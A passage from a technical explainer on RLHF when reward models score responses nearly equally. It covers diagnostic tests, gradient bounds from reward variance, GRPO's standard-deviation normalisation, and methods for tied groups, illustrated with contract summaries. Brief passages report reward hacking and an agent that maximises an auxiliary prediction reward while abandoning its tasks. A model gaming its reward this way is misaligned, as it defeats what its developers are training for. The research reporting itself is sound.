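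Two summaries may therefore differ in quality even if a test detects no preference. If 100 people split 52 to 48, the 95 percent interval for the true share is about 42 to 62 percent, which rules out a strong overall preference but not a mild one. Lee argues that how people compare the summaries matters more than the number of labels. For the contract, that means giving annotators the full text, a list of terms to check and enough time. If hurried readers split evenly but careful readers choose B, the hurried readers missed a difference between the summaries.

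The developer should also record who gave each label and ask some people twice, because an even split can hide firm and opposite preferences.

### What each cause predicts

| Test | Equally good | Opposed preferences | Missing coverage | Omitted quality | Near-identical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword and rescore | Gaps within noise | Gaps within noise | Gaps within noise, which may be large | Gaps within noise | Gaps within noise |
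| Compare texts and facts | No important difference | Often differ in length, detail or format | May differ in any way | Differ in the missed quality | Hardly any difference |
| Compare reward models | Small gaps | Small gaps | Widely varying gaps, or all small | Small gaps | Small gaps |
| Plant flaws | Score drops | Score drops | Erratic change or none | No drop for the missed quality | Score drops |
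| Ask an informed judge | Tie | Depends on the reader described | A winner, if one is better | A winner, if the judge can detect the quality | Tie |
| Collect careful labels | Mostly ties | Firm, opposite choices | A winner, if one is better | A winner, once people check | Mostly ties |

Suppose first that the notice period is an omitted quality. Extracting it from each response gives thirty days in A and ninety in the others. Five reward models all score the responses almost equally. Correcting A's error barely changes its score, but swapping the landlord and tenant lowers it sharply. A judge given the contract ranks B above A whichever comes first, but without the contract it rates them as tied.

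If the reward models have never been trained on contracts, extraction may show the same error, but the five models give widely different score gaps between A and B. Planting a flaw raises some models' scores and lowers others'. A search of the training data finds no contracts, and after the developer adds careful comparisons and retrains, the models all score B higher.

If the scores are close because managers and lawyers want different things, all four summaries would state the terms they include correctly, but A and C would leave out several conditions. The reward models would all give the four summaries similar scores and would penalise planted errors. A judge would prefer B when told that the reader is about to sign, and A when told that the reader has one minute. The repeated human labels then show whether real readers divide in the same way.

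If the four texts are nearly identical, the comparison of texts settles the matter and the remaining tests are unnecessary.

### Causes that can still look the same

Missing coverage can look like an omitted quality when every reward model extrapolates in the same flat way. In both cases, all the models produce small score gaps, and planting the flaw doesn't change their scores. Searching the training data may show which cause is responsible. If it doesn't, the developer can collect more labels using the original procedure and retrain. That should help if the data lacked contracts, but not if the annotators never checked notice periods. Careful labels would fix both problems, so an improvement after using them does not identify the cause.

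A flaw that no available judge can detect is the hardest case to distinguish from equal quality. Suppose summary A presents a penalty clause as binding, B warns that it may not be, and a recent court ruling has made such clauses void. If nobody involved knows about the ruling, the judge and the lawyers may call the two summaries equally good. The reward models agree, and they respond correctly to every planted flaw, because the developer planted only flaws that somebody had thought of. Every test gives the result expected for equally good summaries. Only new information, such as a specialist's opinion or the outcome of a dispute over the clause, could separate the two explanations.

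### Which near-ties to investigate

Most near-ties may be harmless, as the frequent draws on easy arena questions suggest.

When few near-ties hide an important difference, even a good test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 near-ties hide one, and an informed judge detects 80 percent of these but also names a winner in 10 percent of the harmless near-ties. The judge flags 400 real problems and 950 false ones, so only 30 percent of its alarms are correct. If 20 percent of the near-ties hid a difference, 67 percent of its alarms would be correct. A second judge with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, but judges tend to fail on the same items.

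It is therefore better to start with near-ties where a hidden difference is more likely or would do more harm. Near-ties in which the facts extracted from the two responses conflict come first, because at least one response is probably wrong. Prompts about contracts, medicine or code deserve more attention than small talk. A near-tie is also more surprising on a very subjective request, since Tang and colleagues found that users were less likely to declare a draw on the most subjective questions. When many near-ties come from one topic, checking a sample from that topic is more efficient than diagnosing each prompt.

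The developer also needs to check a random sample of near-ties, including some from prompts that look easy, to estimate what share are harmful. If careful checks of 100 randomly chosen near-ties find no important difference, the share is probably below 3 percent, counting only differences that the checkers could detect. Adding some pairs with large score gaps would catch errors like those in the Skywork experiment, where the reward model confidently preferred the wrong response.

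## Why near-equal scores slow policy-gradient training

Suppose the developer keeps the contract prompt in the training set without finding out why its four summaries score alike. RLHF mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which change the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the average score fastest. When every response scores about the same, no direction raises the average by much.

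### The gradient for one prompt

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to this prompt, and r(y) the response's score. The average score is J = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all possible responses. Its gradient, the list of rates at which J changes with each parameter, is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The second form is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so a few samples are enough to estimate it.

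The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. Subtracting the same baseline b from every score therefore leaves the gradient unchanged:

∇J = average of (r(y) − b) ∇log π(y).

The factor r(y) − b is the advantage. If every response scores exactly 2.3, J is 2.3 whatever the policy does, so the gradient is zero. The baseline still affects the gradient estimate. Without one, each sampled summary's term in the estimate is weighted by 2.3, which favours whatever the policy happened to sample, and these terms cancel only over many samples. With a baseline of 2.3, every term is zero.

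If a policy can produce only the four nearly tied summaries, each with its own adjustable parameter and a starting probability of 25 percent, the gradient for each parameter is π(y) times the advantage. For A, this is 0.25 × (2.31 − 2.295) = 0.00375. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises A's probability to 25.1 percent. If the score gaps were 100 times as large, the same step would raise it to 35 percent.

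A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, extends this to any policy:

size of the gradient ≤ standard deviation of the scores × typical size of ∇log π(y),

where "typical" means the root mean square. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language-model agents, proves a version of this bound for each prompt. It works in one direction only: a small spread guarantees a small gradient, but a large spread does not guarantee a large one.

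### Flat prompts in practice

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, first identified this as a general obstacle to training language models. For scores between −1 and 1, they proved that

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × S × (standard deviation of the scores)^(2/3),

where L is the maximum response length in tokens and S measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The average score does not appear in the bound. A prompt on which every response is equally bad is therefore as flat as one on which every response is excellent.

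Three of the seven datasets examined contained many prompts whose responses earned nearly equal rewards. In one, NarrativeQA, the model had to answer questions about a text, but it often just continued the text, and nearly all of its responses earned the same low reward. Across the training prompts, the initial spread of rewards had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the average reward, compared with 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers.

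Poor sampling could also explain this, since a policy cannot learn from good answers it never produces. The researchers therefore built small classification tasks where they could calculate the exact gradient over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on inputs with near-equal scores.

On NarrativeQA, default training reached an average reward of 0.101 on the training prompts. The usual adjustments all gave lower rewards: raising the learning rate to 10 to 1,000 times the default, sampling more randomly, and adding a bonus for varied outputs. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so prompts with near-equal scores still contribute relatively little. Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments, has the same limitation because it rescales the update for the whole batch.

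Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the final reward to 0.537. Its loss is the negative log probability of a reference answer, whose gradient can be large even when the policy almost never gives that answer. A short version with 40 percent of the usual steps and 1 percent of the labelled examples reached 96 percent of the full version's reward. For the contract prompt, a few summaries written by lawyers could serve the same purpose, provided the reward model scores them higher than the policy's own.

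### How variance limits the speed of learning

A small gradient at the start does not prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to move. Razin and colleagues rule this out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They show that low reward variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, which limits how fast the gradient can grow. Their Theorem 1 states that the time needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least

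constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The average is over the training prompts and uses the starting policy. Time here is roughly the number of steps times the learning rate. The constant depends on the required gain, the response length, the network's sensitivity to its parameters and the strength of the KL penalty. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the training reward, with or without a KL penalty. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

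If a reward model shrinks every gap tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and the minimum time rises by a factor of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The slowdown can be larger. In the four-summary example, shrinking the gaps tenfold also shrinks the gradient tenfold. For a simplified linear model, *Vanishing Gradients* proves a lower bound on training time that grows a hundredfold when the standard deviation falls tenfold.

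The theorem uses an average over prompts, so it does not imply that one flat prompt slows a whole training run. The earlier bound on each prompt's gradient shows only that the flat prompt adds little to the update.

### An accurate scorer that taught slowly

The Bradley–Terry loss encourages a reward model to score responses far apart, but accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues tested what happens when a reward model does well on accuracy but not separation, or the reverse. They used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true human preferences and trained five reward models to predict its choices. The models differed in the share of training prompts that had on-policy response pairs, written by the policy itself, rather than off-policy pairs, written by other models. A sixth scorer kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores.

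They put all the scores on a common scale and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, against each scorer. They used RLOO, which sets the baseline for each response to the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Scorer | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
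| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate scorer, which had compressed gaps between its scores, raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate scorers. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM, which defined the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in the training reward and 0.834 with the gain in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain in the true reward, at 0.940.

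These correlations come from only six scorers. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance and by on-policy accuracy, so their results cannot show which of the two mattered. The main evidence that variance matters comes from the scorer with compressed gaps, which was perfectly accurate, yet training with it was still slow.

Off-policy accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model worked in training. The reward model trained without on-policy pairs was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses but the least accurate on the policy's own. Such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on responses from the policy they are training, which public benchmarks do not provide.

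Accuracy matters more in longer runs. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest reward variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in the reward it assigned, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward.

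### Flat for one policy, informative for another

Suppose a reward model gives 3.3 to summaries that mention the penalty clause and 2.3 to all others. One policy mentions the clause in half of its summaries, so its reward variance is 0.25. Another mentions it in one summary in a thousand, so its variance is about 0.001. If all the training prompts were like this, the minimum time in Theorem 1 would be about 6.3 times as long for the second policy. Both policies use the same reward model, so the ranking of any pair of summaries is the same in both cases.

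Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result with two reward models, each of which gives a high score to a different good response. A policy that often produces one of these responses learns quickly from the reward model that scores that response highly and arbitrarily slowly from the other. In their experiments with Pythia and Llama policies, which public reward model raised the true reward most also depended on the starting policy.

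A prompt can therefore stop being flat during training. If updates from other prompts teach the second policy to mention penalty clauses, its summaries will start to receive different scores.

### Raising the variance artificially

The simplest way to raise reward variance is to multiply every score by a constant. Razin and colleagues report that this did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. One likely reason is that scaling also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the baseline is the average score, the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate equals the reward variance times a factor that depends only on the policy. Multiplying the scores by 10 therefore makes both the gradient and the noise's standard deviation 10 times as large, so the estimate is no more reliable.

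Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, propose changing the spacing between scores instead. For each group of responses, their method chooses new scores that maximize the variance while keeping the same average, staying within the reward model's range and not reversing any ranking. They prove that the solution needs at most three different values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between.

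Applied to the contract summaries, with a range of 0 to 4 and equal starting probabilities, the method gives:

| Summary | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.31 | 4 |
| C | 2.30 | 4 |
| B | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| D | 2.28 | 0 |

The average is still 2.295, but the variance is about 25,000 times as large. If A misstates the notice period, the method has increased an incorrect summary's lead over two correct ones, from 0.02 to 2.82 over B and from 0.03 to 4 over D.

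Yang and colleagues tested the method on Pythia with two public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Averaged over four runs, the method gave a higher true reward than ordinary training after the same number of steps. They trained with GRPO, which already divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so the improvement must come from the new spacing rather than the larger scale.

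Viswanathan and colleagues object that the source of the variance matters more than its size. The policy learns something useful when scores vary because the responses differ in quality. When the responses are equally good, it learns the reward model's quirks instead, and more samples would not remove that variance if the quirks are consistent. For example, if a reward model always scores one of two equally good phrasings higher, the policy will learn to use that phrasing.

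Random grading errors can create reward variance that doesn't help training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses graders that mark each response 0 or 1 and sometimes make mistakes. If a grader assigns the two marks at random with equal probability, the reward variance is 0.25, the highest possible for such marks. But good and bad responses then have the same expected advantage, so the policy drifts at random without systematically improving.

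Some real differences in quality are also better left out of the score, at least for a while. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common, mediocre response can draw probability away from a rare, excellent one. Suppose a policy produces a mediocre summary (score 0.5) 50 percent of the time, an excellent one (score 1) 1 percent of the time, and a useless one (score 0) otherwise. The average score is 0.26. If each summary has its own parameter, the expected gradient for that parameter is the summary's probability times the difference between its score and the average. This is 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 for the mediocre summary and 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 for the excellent one.

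If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre summary 0 as well, the average falls to 0.01. The push on the mediocre summary becomes −0.005, and the push on the excellent one rises to 0.0099. The policy now moves towards the excellent summary, even though the reward variance has fallen from 0.067 to 0.010. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can stall near a mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time, and that this kind of scoring error can prevent the stall.

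### What still moves the policy on a flat prompt

The KL penalty acts on every prompt, including flat ones. Including it amounts to replacing each score with

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / reference probability of y).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the penalty has no effect. Suppose later updates double the probability of summary A. With β = 0.1, A's adjusted score falls by 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. That is more than twice the gap between A and D, so on this prompt the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

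The penalty also determines where the policy would end up after unlimited training. Under the first section's formula for the best policy, a gap of 0.03 multiplies the odds of A over D by exp(0.03 / β), which is 1.35 for β = 0.1 and 20 for β = 0.01. With a weak penalty and enough training, the policy could learn a strong preference from a gap that is only noise.

Updates from other prompts are often a stronger influence, because one set of parameters produces the responses to all of them. Shang and colleagues give a formula for how this works among the responses to a single prompt. In their simplified policy, a list of features represents each response, and the push on response y is the sum over all responses z of

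π(z) × advantage of z × similarity between the features of z and y.

The same reasoning applies across prompts that share parameters. In the earlier example, summary A's own contribution was 0.00375, taking its similarity to itself as 1. If a response to another prompt has a probability of 0.25, an advantage of 1 and a similarity to A of 0.5, it contributes 0.125, about 33 times as much. So if the reward model gives higher scores to short, confident answers on other prompts, the contract summaries may also become shorter and more confident, even though their own scores barely change the policy.

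### What happens to omitted qualities

These outside influences matter most when responses with nearly equal scores actually differ in quality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser whose objective includes only some of the qualities people care about. More of any quality is better, but each uses up a limited resource, so beyond some point increasing one requires decreasing another.

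Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every omitted quality will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted quality slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included one.

The outcome may still be better than the starting point, so a second theorem gives conditions under which people end up worse off. One condition is that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if benefits and costs add up across qualities, each quality's benefit per unit of resource falls towards zero as the quality increases, and its marginal cost stays above some positive amount. Optimising any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually pushes total value below whatever level one chooses, provided at least one omitted quality can fall low enough.

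Their example is a recommendation system with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can sum to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each quality is 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If it starts with little revenue and engagement, total value first rises and then falls, so early results can look good.

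For contract summaries, the limited resource could be length. If the reward model gives higher scores to short, readable text and doesn't penalise missing conditions, leaving out conditions makes room for what it rewards. But getting a notice period wrong saves no space, since "thirty days" is as short as "ninety days". The theorem therefore provides no reason to expect that kind of accuracy to fall unless it competes with something the score rewards. Without such competition, training on the score creates no pressure to either preserve or reduce accuracy.

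RLHF also differs from the model in that developers usually stop training early and use a KL penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser can hold every omitted quality constant, gains in a suitably chosen objective are real gains. A KL penalty only partly provides this protection, because it limits the total change in the policy's distribution, and even a small change could remove an important condition.

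Their other remedy is to keep revising the objective, which should include the qualities that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. Small improvements in the objective then raise total value, as long as the optimiser does not waste resources and people update the objective before conditions change too much. For the contract prompt, the developer could check new summaries for missing conditions after each round of training and add comparisons that penalise the omissions before the next round.

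## Exact ties and near-ties in group-normalised training

In the previous section, flat prompts barely moved the policy because the advantages were as small as the gaps between the scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes that safeguard. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, often eight or sixteen, and computes

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε),

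where the mean and standard deviation (std) come from the group's own scores and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The four contract summaries have a mean of 2.295 and a standard deviation of 0.0112, which gives:

| Summary | Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.31 | +0.015 | +1.34 |
| C | 2.30 | +0.005 | +0.45 |
| B | 2.29 | −0.005 | −0.45 |
| D | 2.28 | −0.015 | −1.34 |

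Scores of 3.8, 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 would produce the same advantages, although their gaps are a hundred times as large. In the simple policy with one parameter per summary, one step with these advantages raises A's probability from 25 to 34 percent, compared with 25.1 percent when the raw gaps were used as advantages. If A misstates the notice period, GRPO strongly reinforces the error and makes D, which states the period correctly, less likely. The scores are repeatable, so A will come first again whenever the policy samples these four summaries.

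An exact tie has the opposite effect. If all four summaries score 2.30, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. Without ε the formula would give 0/0, and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SCOPE-RL* that standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* that only the KL penalty remains in the objective for such a prompt.

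A very small change can move a group from one regime to the other. If one of the four tied summaries scores 2.31 instead of 2.30, its advantage rises from 0 to +1.73, the largest value possible in a group of four.

### When ε matters

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) and *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) both set ε to 0.000001. This changes the advantages in the table by less than 0.01%. It would halve an advantage only if the standard deviation were also 0.000001, and a reward model rarely scores different texts that closely.

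The formula also works with a larger ε. If rewording typically moves the score by 0.1, a developer could set ε to 0.1. Summary A's advantage would then be 0.13, while the advantages in a group with a standard deviation of 1 would shrink by only 9 percent. The right ε depends on the scale of the scores, so it would have to change with the reward model.

Training on a near-tie does less harm when the texts are nearly identical. If the only difference between A and D is that one has "must give" and the other "has to give", their opposite advantages largely cancel on the words they share. The remaining update favours one phrase over the other, which does little harm when the phrases mean the same thing.

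### How the division amplifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse the division by treating each score as the response's true quality plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly

variance of true quality + τ².

Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation gives every group a variance of 1, however little the responses differ in quality. If the noise in the rewards has variance τ², its share of the normalised variance is τ² / (variance of true quality + τ²).

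Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up 1 percent of the reward variance. On a second prompt, where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, it makes up 80 percent. Dividing by each group's standard deviation leaves these percentages unchanged but gives the two prompts equal weight, so noise accounts for 40 percent of the squared advantages across both. Without the division, noise would account for only 2 percent, because the second prompt's advantages would be so small.

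Random variation in an LLM judge's verdicts tends to average out over many rounds of training, but a reward model's consistent quirks do not.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. They ran GRPO with and without the division. The reward was either the reward model's score alone or that score multiplied by one of two measures of how much a response differed from the others in its group. GPT-4o judged the quality of the trained models on two benchmarks, and a third benchmark measured how many distinct answers each model gave to the same request.

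| Reward | Division by std | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

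Removing the division helped in eight of nine comparisons, and the exception is well within the benchmark's margin of error. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, which is consistent with the noise explanation because those rewards contain almost no noise. The comparisons did not separate near-tied prompts from the rest, so the link to near-ties is an inference from the formula.

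### Removing the standard deviation

The idea of dropping the division by the standard deviation came from Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant that uses only the score minus the group mean. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the argument for this was that with pass/fail rewards, the division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail.

In a group of eight responses with four correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The squared advantages add up to 8 in both groups. Without division by the standard deviation, they would add up to 2 in the first group and 0.875 in the second, so the division increases the weight of the lopsided group relative to the even one by a factor of 2.3.

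A lone success deserves that weight if the policy has found a real solution, but the success may have been luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training small models on one hard mathematics problem at a time. Some of these runs improved performance on other problems, but many made it much worse. In one case, the response to a geometry problem was just the number 40, which was correct, so GRPO reinforced answering without any reasoning.

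Dr. GRPO avoids both kinds of amplification, but flat prompts then have little effect on training again. This wastes useful signal if the gaps are small because the reward model compresses real differences, as the perfectly accurate but slow scorer in the previous section did. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore those differences to full size, but it would also enlarge meaningless ones. Choosing between the two versions therefore means judging which kind is more common in the training data.

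### Small added rewards that take over tied groups

Developers often add a second reward for brevity or correct formatting, and give it a low weight so that it matters only when the main rewards are equal. In GRPO, the low weight does not limit the second reward's influence in those cases.

Gwak and Ritter show why. Suppose every response in a group earns the same main reward, and response i also earns λ × b_i, where b_i is the second reward and λ its weight. Subtracting the group mean removes the main reward and leaves λ(b_i − mean of b). The standard deviation is λ times the standard deviation of b. Dividing the numerator and denominator by λ gives

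advantage of response i = (b_i − mean of b) / (std of b + ε/λ).

Unless λ is tiny enough for ε/λ to matter, the weight has no effect.

Suppose four correct answers have 90, 100, 110 and 120 words, and the developer subtracts a small penalty for each word. The advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.0001 per word. In a group with two correct and two incorrect answers, the main reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the smaller penalty changes each advantage by less than 0.01.

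Wang shows how badly this can go wrong. He trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. A second reward, weighted at 0.1, encouraged the agent to predict its next observation. These prediction rewards could add up to at most 0.1 over a whole task. But early in training, all four attempts at a task often failed, and then they differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions.

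Across several environments and model sizes, eleven runs kept this reward along with GRPO's ordinary division, and all eleven collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks, because they had settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference: success ended at 0 or 1 percent in all three runs, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9. (They could exceed the limit for a group of four because the training code standardised the rewards for every step of all four attempts together, up to 200 values.)

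Removing only the division restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward. Skipping groups in which every attempt failed recovered only part of the loss, leaving a shortfall of 9.9 points. In every collapse, the added reward kept varying within groups, and the agent could raise it without doing the task.

A learned reward model can have such a second reward built in. If its scores don't depend on the notice period or any other difference in the four summaries' content, they may still be slightly higher for shorter text. Length then determines the whole update, however weak its effect on the scores.

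Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* after adding a length-dependent term with a weight of 0.01 to the reward for wrong answers. Over 1,200 steps, a small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 88.8 to 65.8 percent, and its average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. They attribute this partly to groups in which every answer is wrong and only the lengths differ.

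This evidence is weaker than Wang's. All of these runs also had a larger bonus for short correct answers, and one of two runs with no length term for wrong answers also collapsed. As printed, the reward formula gives longer wrong answers higher scores, so it does not explain why responses became shorter. The paper also describes advantages growing without limit as the lengths converge, but in its two-response example, the advantages are always +1 and −1.

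### How often pass/fail groups tie

Exact ties are rare with reward models that output many decimal places and common with scorers that mark answers only right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all n responses get the same mark with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that all eight responses tie is under 1 percent when p is 0.5, 43 percent when p is 0.9, and 92 percent when p is 0.99. Over this range, ties become more common as the policy improves.

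In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 mathematics problems. During training, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent. Because they used no KL penalty, those responses contributed nothing to the update. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 percent and then fell to 43.0 percent. Hu and colleagues saw the same trend in agents that operate phone apps, where the share of advantages smaller than 0.01 in absolute value rose from 14 to 48 percent.

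A pass/fail scorer that cannot rank a group of responses thus produces no update, but a learned reward model that is equally unable to rank them can still produce a full-size update in a direction that may be meaningless.

### Discarding tied groups or predicting them

DAPO, an open-source training system published in 2025, discards groups in which all responses pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. When pass/fail rewards are compared within a group, this loses no training signal for the current policy, because every response in a tied group has an advantage of zero. With a learned reward model, the rule removes almost no groups, because even close scores such as 2.31 and 2.28 are not equal. The four summaries would pass the filter and keep their advantages of 1.34, unless the developer discarded groups whose spread in scores was below a tolerance.

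Discarding responses after generating them is expensive. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, try to predict which prompts will produce mixed groups before sampling any responses. Their method divides the candidate prompts into two pools:

- Prompts whose last group was mixed go into one pool, and the method favours those with a success rate near one half.
- Prompts that the policy has not yet tried, or whose last group tied, go into the other. The method estimates their success rates from those of similar prompts, where similarity depends on the model's internal representation of each prompt.

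It then adjusts how many prompts it takes from each pool so that about 90 percent of the groups in a batch should be mixed. The researchers compared this with DAPO's rule and with DPS, an earlier method that predicts from each prompt's own history. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses generated, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Responses generated, 7B model | Accuracy, 7B model |
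|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, random prompts | 573,000 | 37.0% | 369,000 | 45.2% |
| DAPO's rule | 1,260,000 | 38.0% | 768,000 | 45.6% |
| DPS | 573,000 | 38.2% | 369,000 | 45.8% |
| LEEPS | 573,000 | 39.2% | 369,000 | 47.5% |

DAPO's rule required more than twice as many responses for gains of 1.0 and 0.4 points. LEEPS did better without generating extra responses. Choosing prompts from the second pool at random, instead of using similar prompts as a guide, reduced accuracy to 37.5 and 45.9 percent, so the predictions accounted for much of the gain. *Where Groups Split* (2026) also proposes a way to predict which groups will have some variance.

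All of these predictions assume that scores tie because the problem is too easy or too hard for the current policy. The assumption fits mathematics with reliable answer checking, but it fails when scores on a contract prompt tie because the reward model is insensitive to the notice period, since improving the policy would not separate those scores.

*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead attributes the problem to sampling. Its method, ERPO, adjusts the sampling temperature using each prompt's history, so that the policy can again produce varied responses to prompts that have stopped giving a signal. This could help if the policy keeps writing nearly the same summary, but if the summaries already differ in ways the score doesn't reflect, more variation of the same kind won't help.

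### Learning from tied groups

When all eight answers in a group are correct, all eight are worth repeating, but GRPO loses this information by subtracting the group mean. *No Prompt Left Behind* (2026) introduced RL-ZVP to recover it. The method rewards responses in all-correct groups and penalises those in all-wrong groups. Within a response, it gives higher advantages to tokens the policy was less certain about.

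Hu and colleagues reach a similar result by adding two imaginary responses to each group, one scoring 0 and the other 1, before computing the mean and standard deviation. In a group of four, if all the real responses score 1, each gets an advantage of +0.45, and if all score 0, each gets −0.45. (Their full method then rescales these values.)

Both methods need scores whose absolute level is meaningful. A pass qualifies because it is good regardless of how the other responses did. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so when four summaries all score 2.3, the score gives no basis for either method to reward or penalise them.

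The evidence on using uncertainty to assign credit within a response is mixed. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that a token's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether it helped the answer. Its method instead estimates each token's correctness, and did 3.2 percent better than RL-ZVP on average when both trained only on tied groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the policy on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. On two small models, RL-ZVP did slightly better on text tasks (29.0 against 28.1 and 47.5 against 47.1) and slightly worse on image tasks.

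Another approach is to measure differences in quality that the pass/fail mark misses. Tan and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning in each correct answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. They standardised these grades using only the correct answers and added the result to the ordinary advantage. The share of responses with zero advantage stayed at about 44 percent, and accuracy on OlympiadBench reached 51.3 percent.

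As in the training that ruined Wang's agents, a second score decides the update when the first one ties. Tan and colleagues ran controls that help explain why the outcome was different. When they replaced the grades with random numbers, the policy did worse than with plain GRPO and deteriorated late in training. When they graded correct answers by length, accuracy rose briefly to 47.0 percent and then fell to 40.5. So breaking ties helped only when the second score measured real differences in quality. The grader's marks for correct answers matched the majority of three human annotators 94.6 percent of the time.

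Gwak and Ritter had less success with a tie-breaker based on the policy's confidence patterns. They trained on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the most common answer as correct. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 25.5 percent without the tie-breaker, 26.0 with random scores and 27.6 with their score, but the confidence interval for the gain over random scores included zero. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing on average. Unanimous groups are also risky here, because all eight responses may share a wrong answer.

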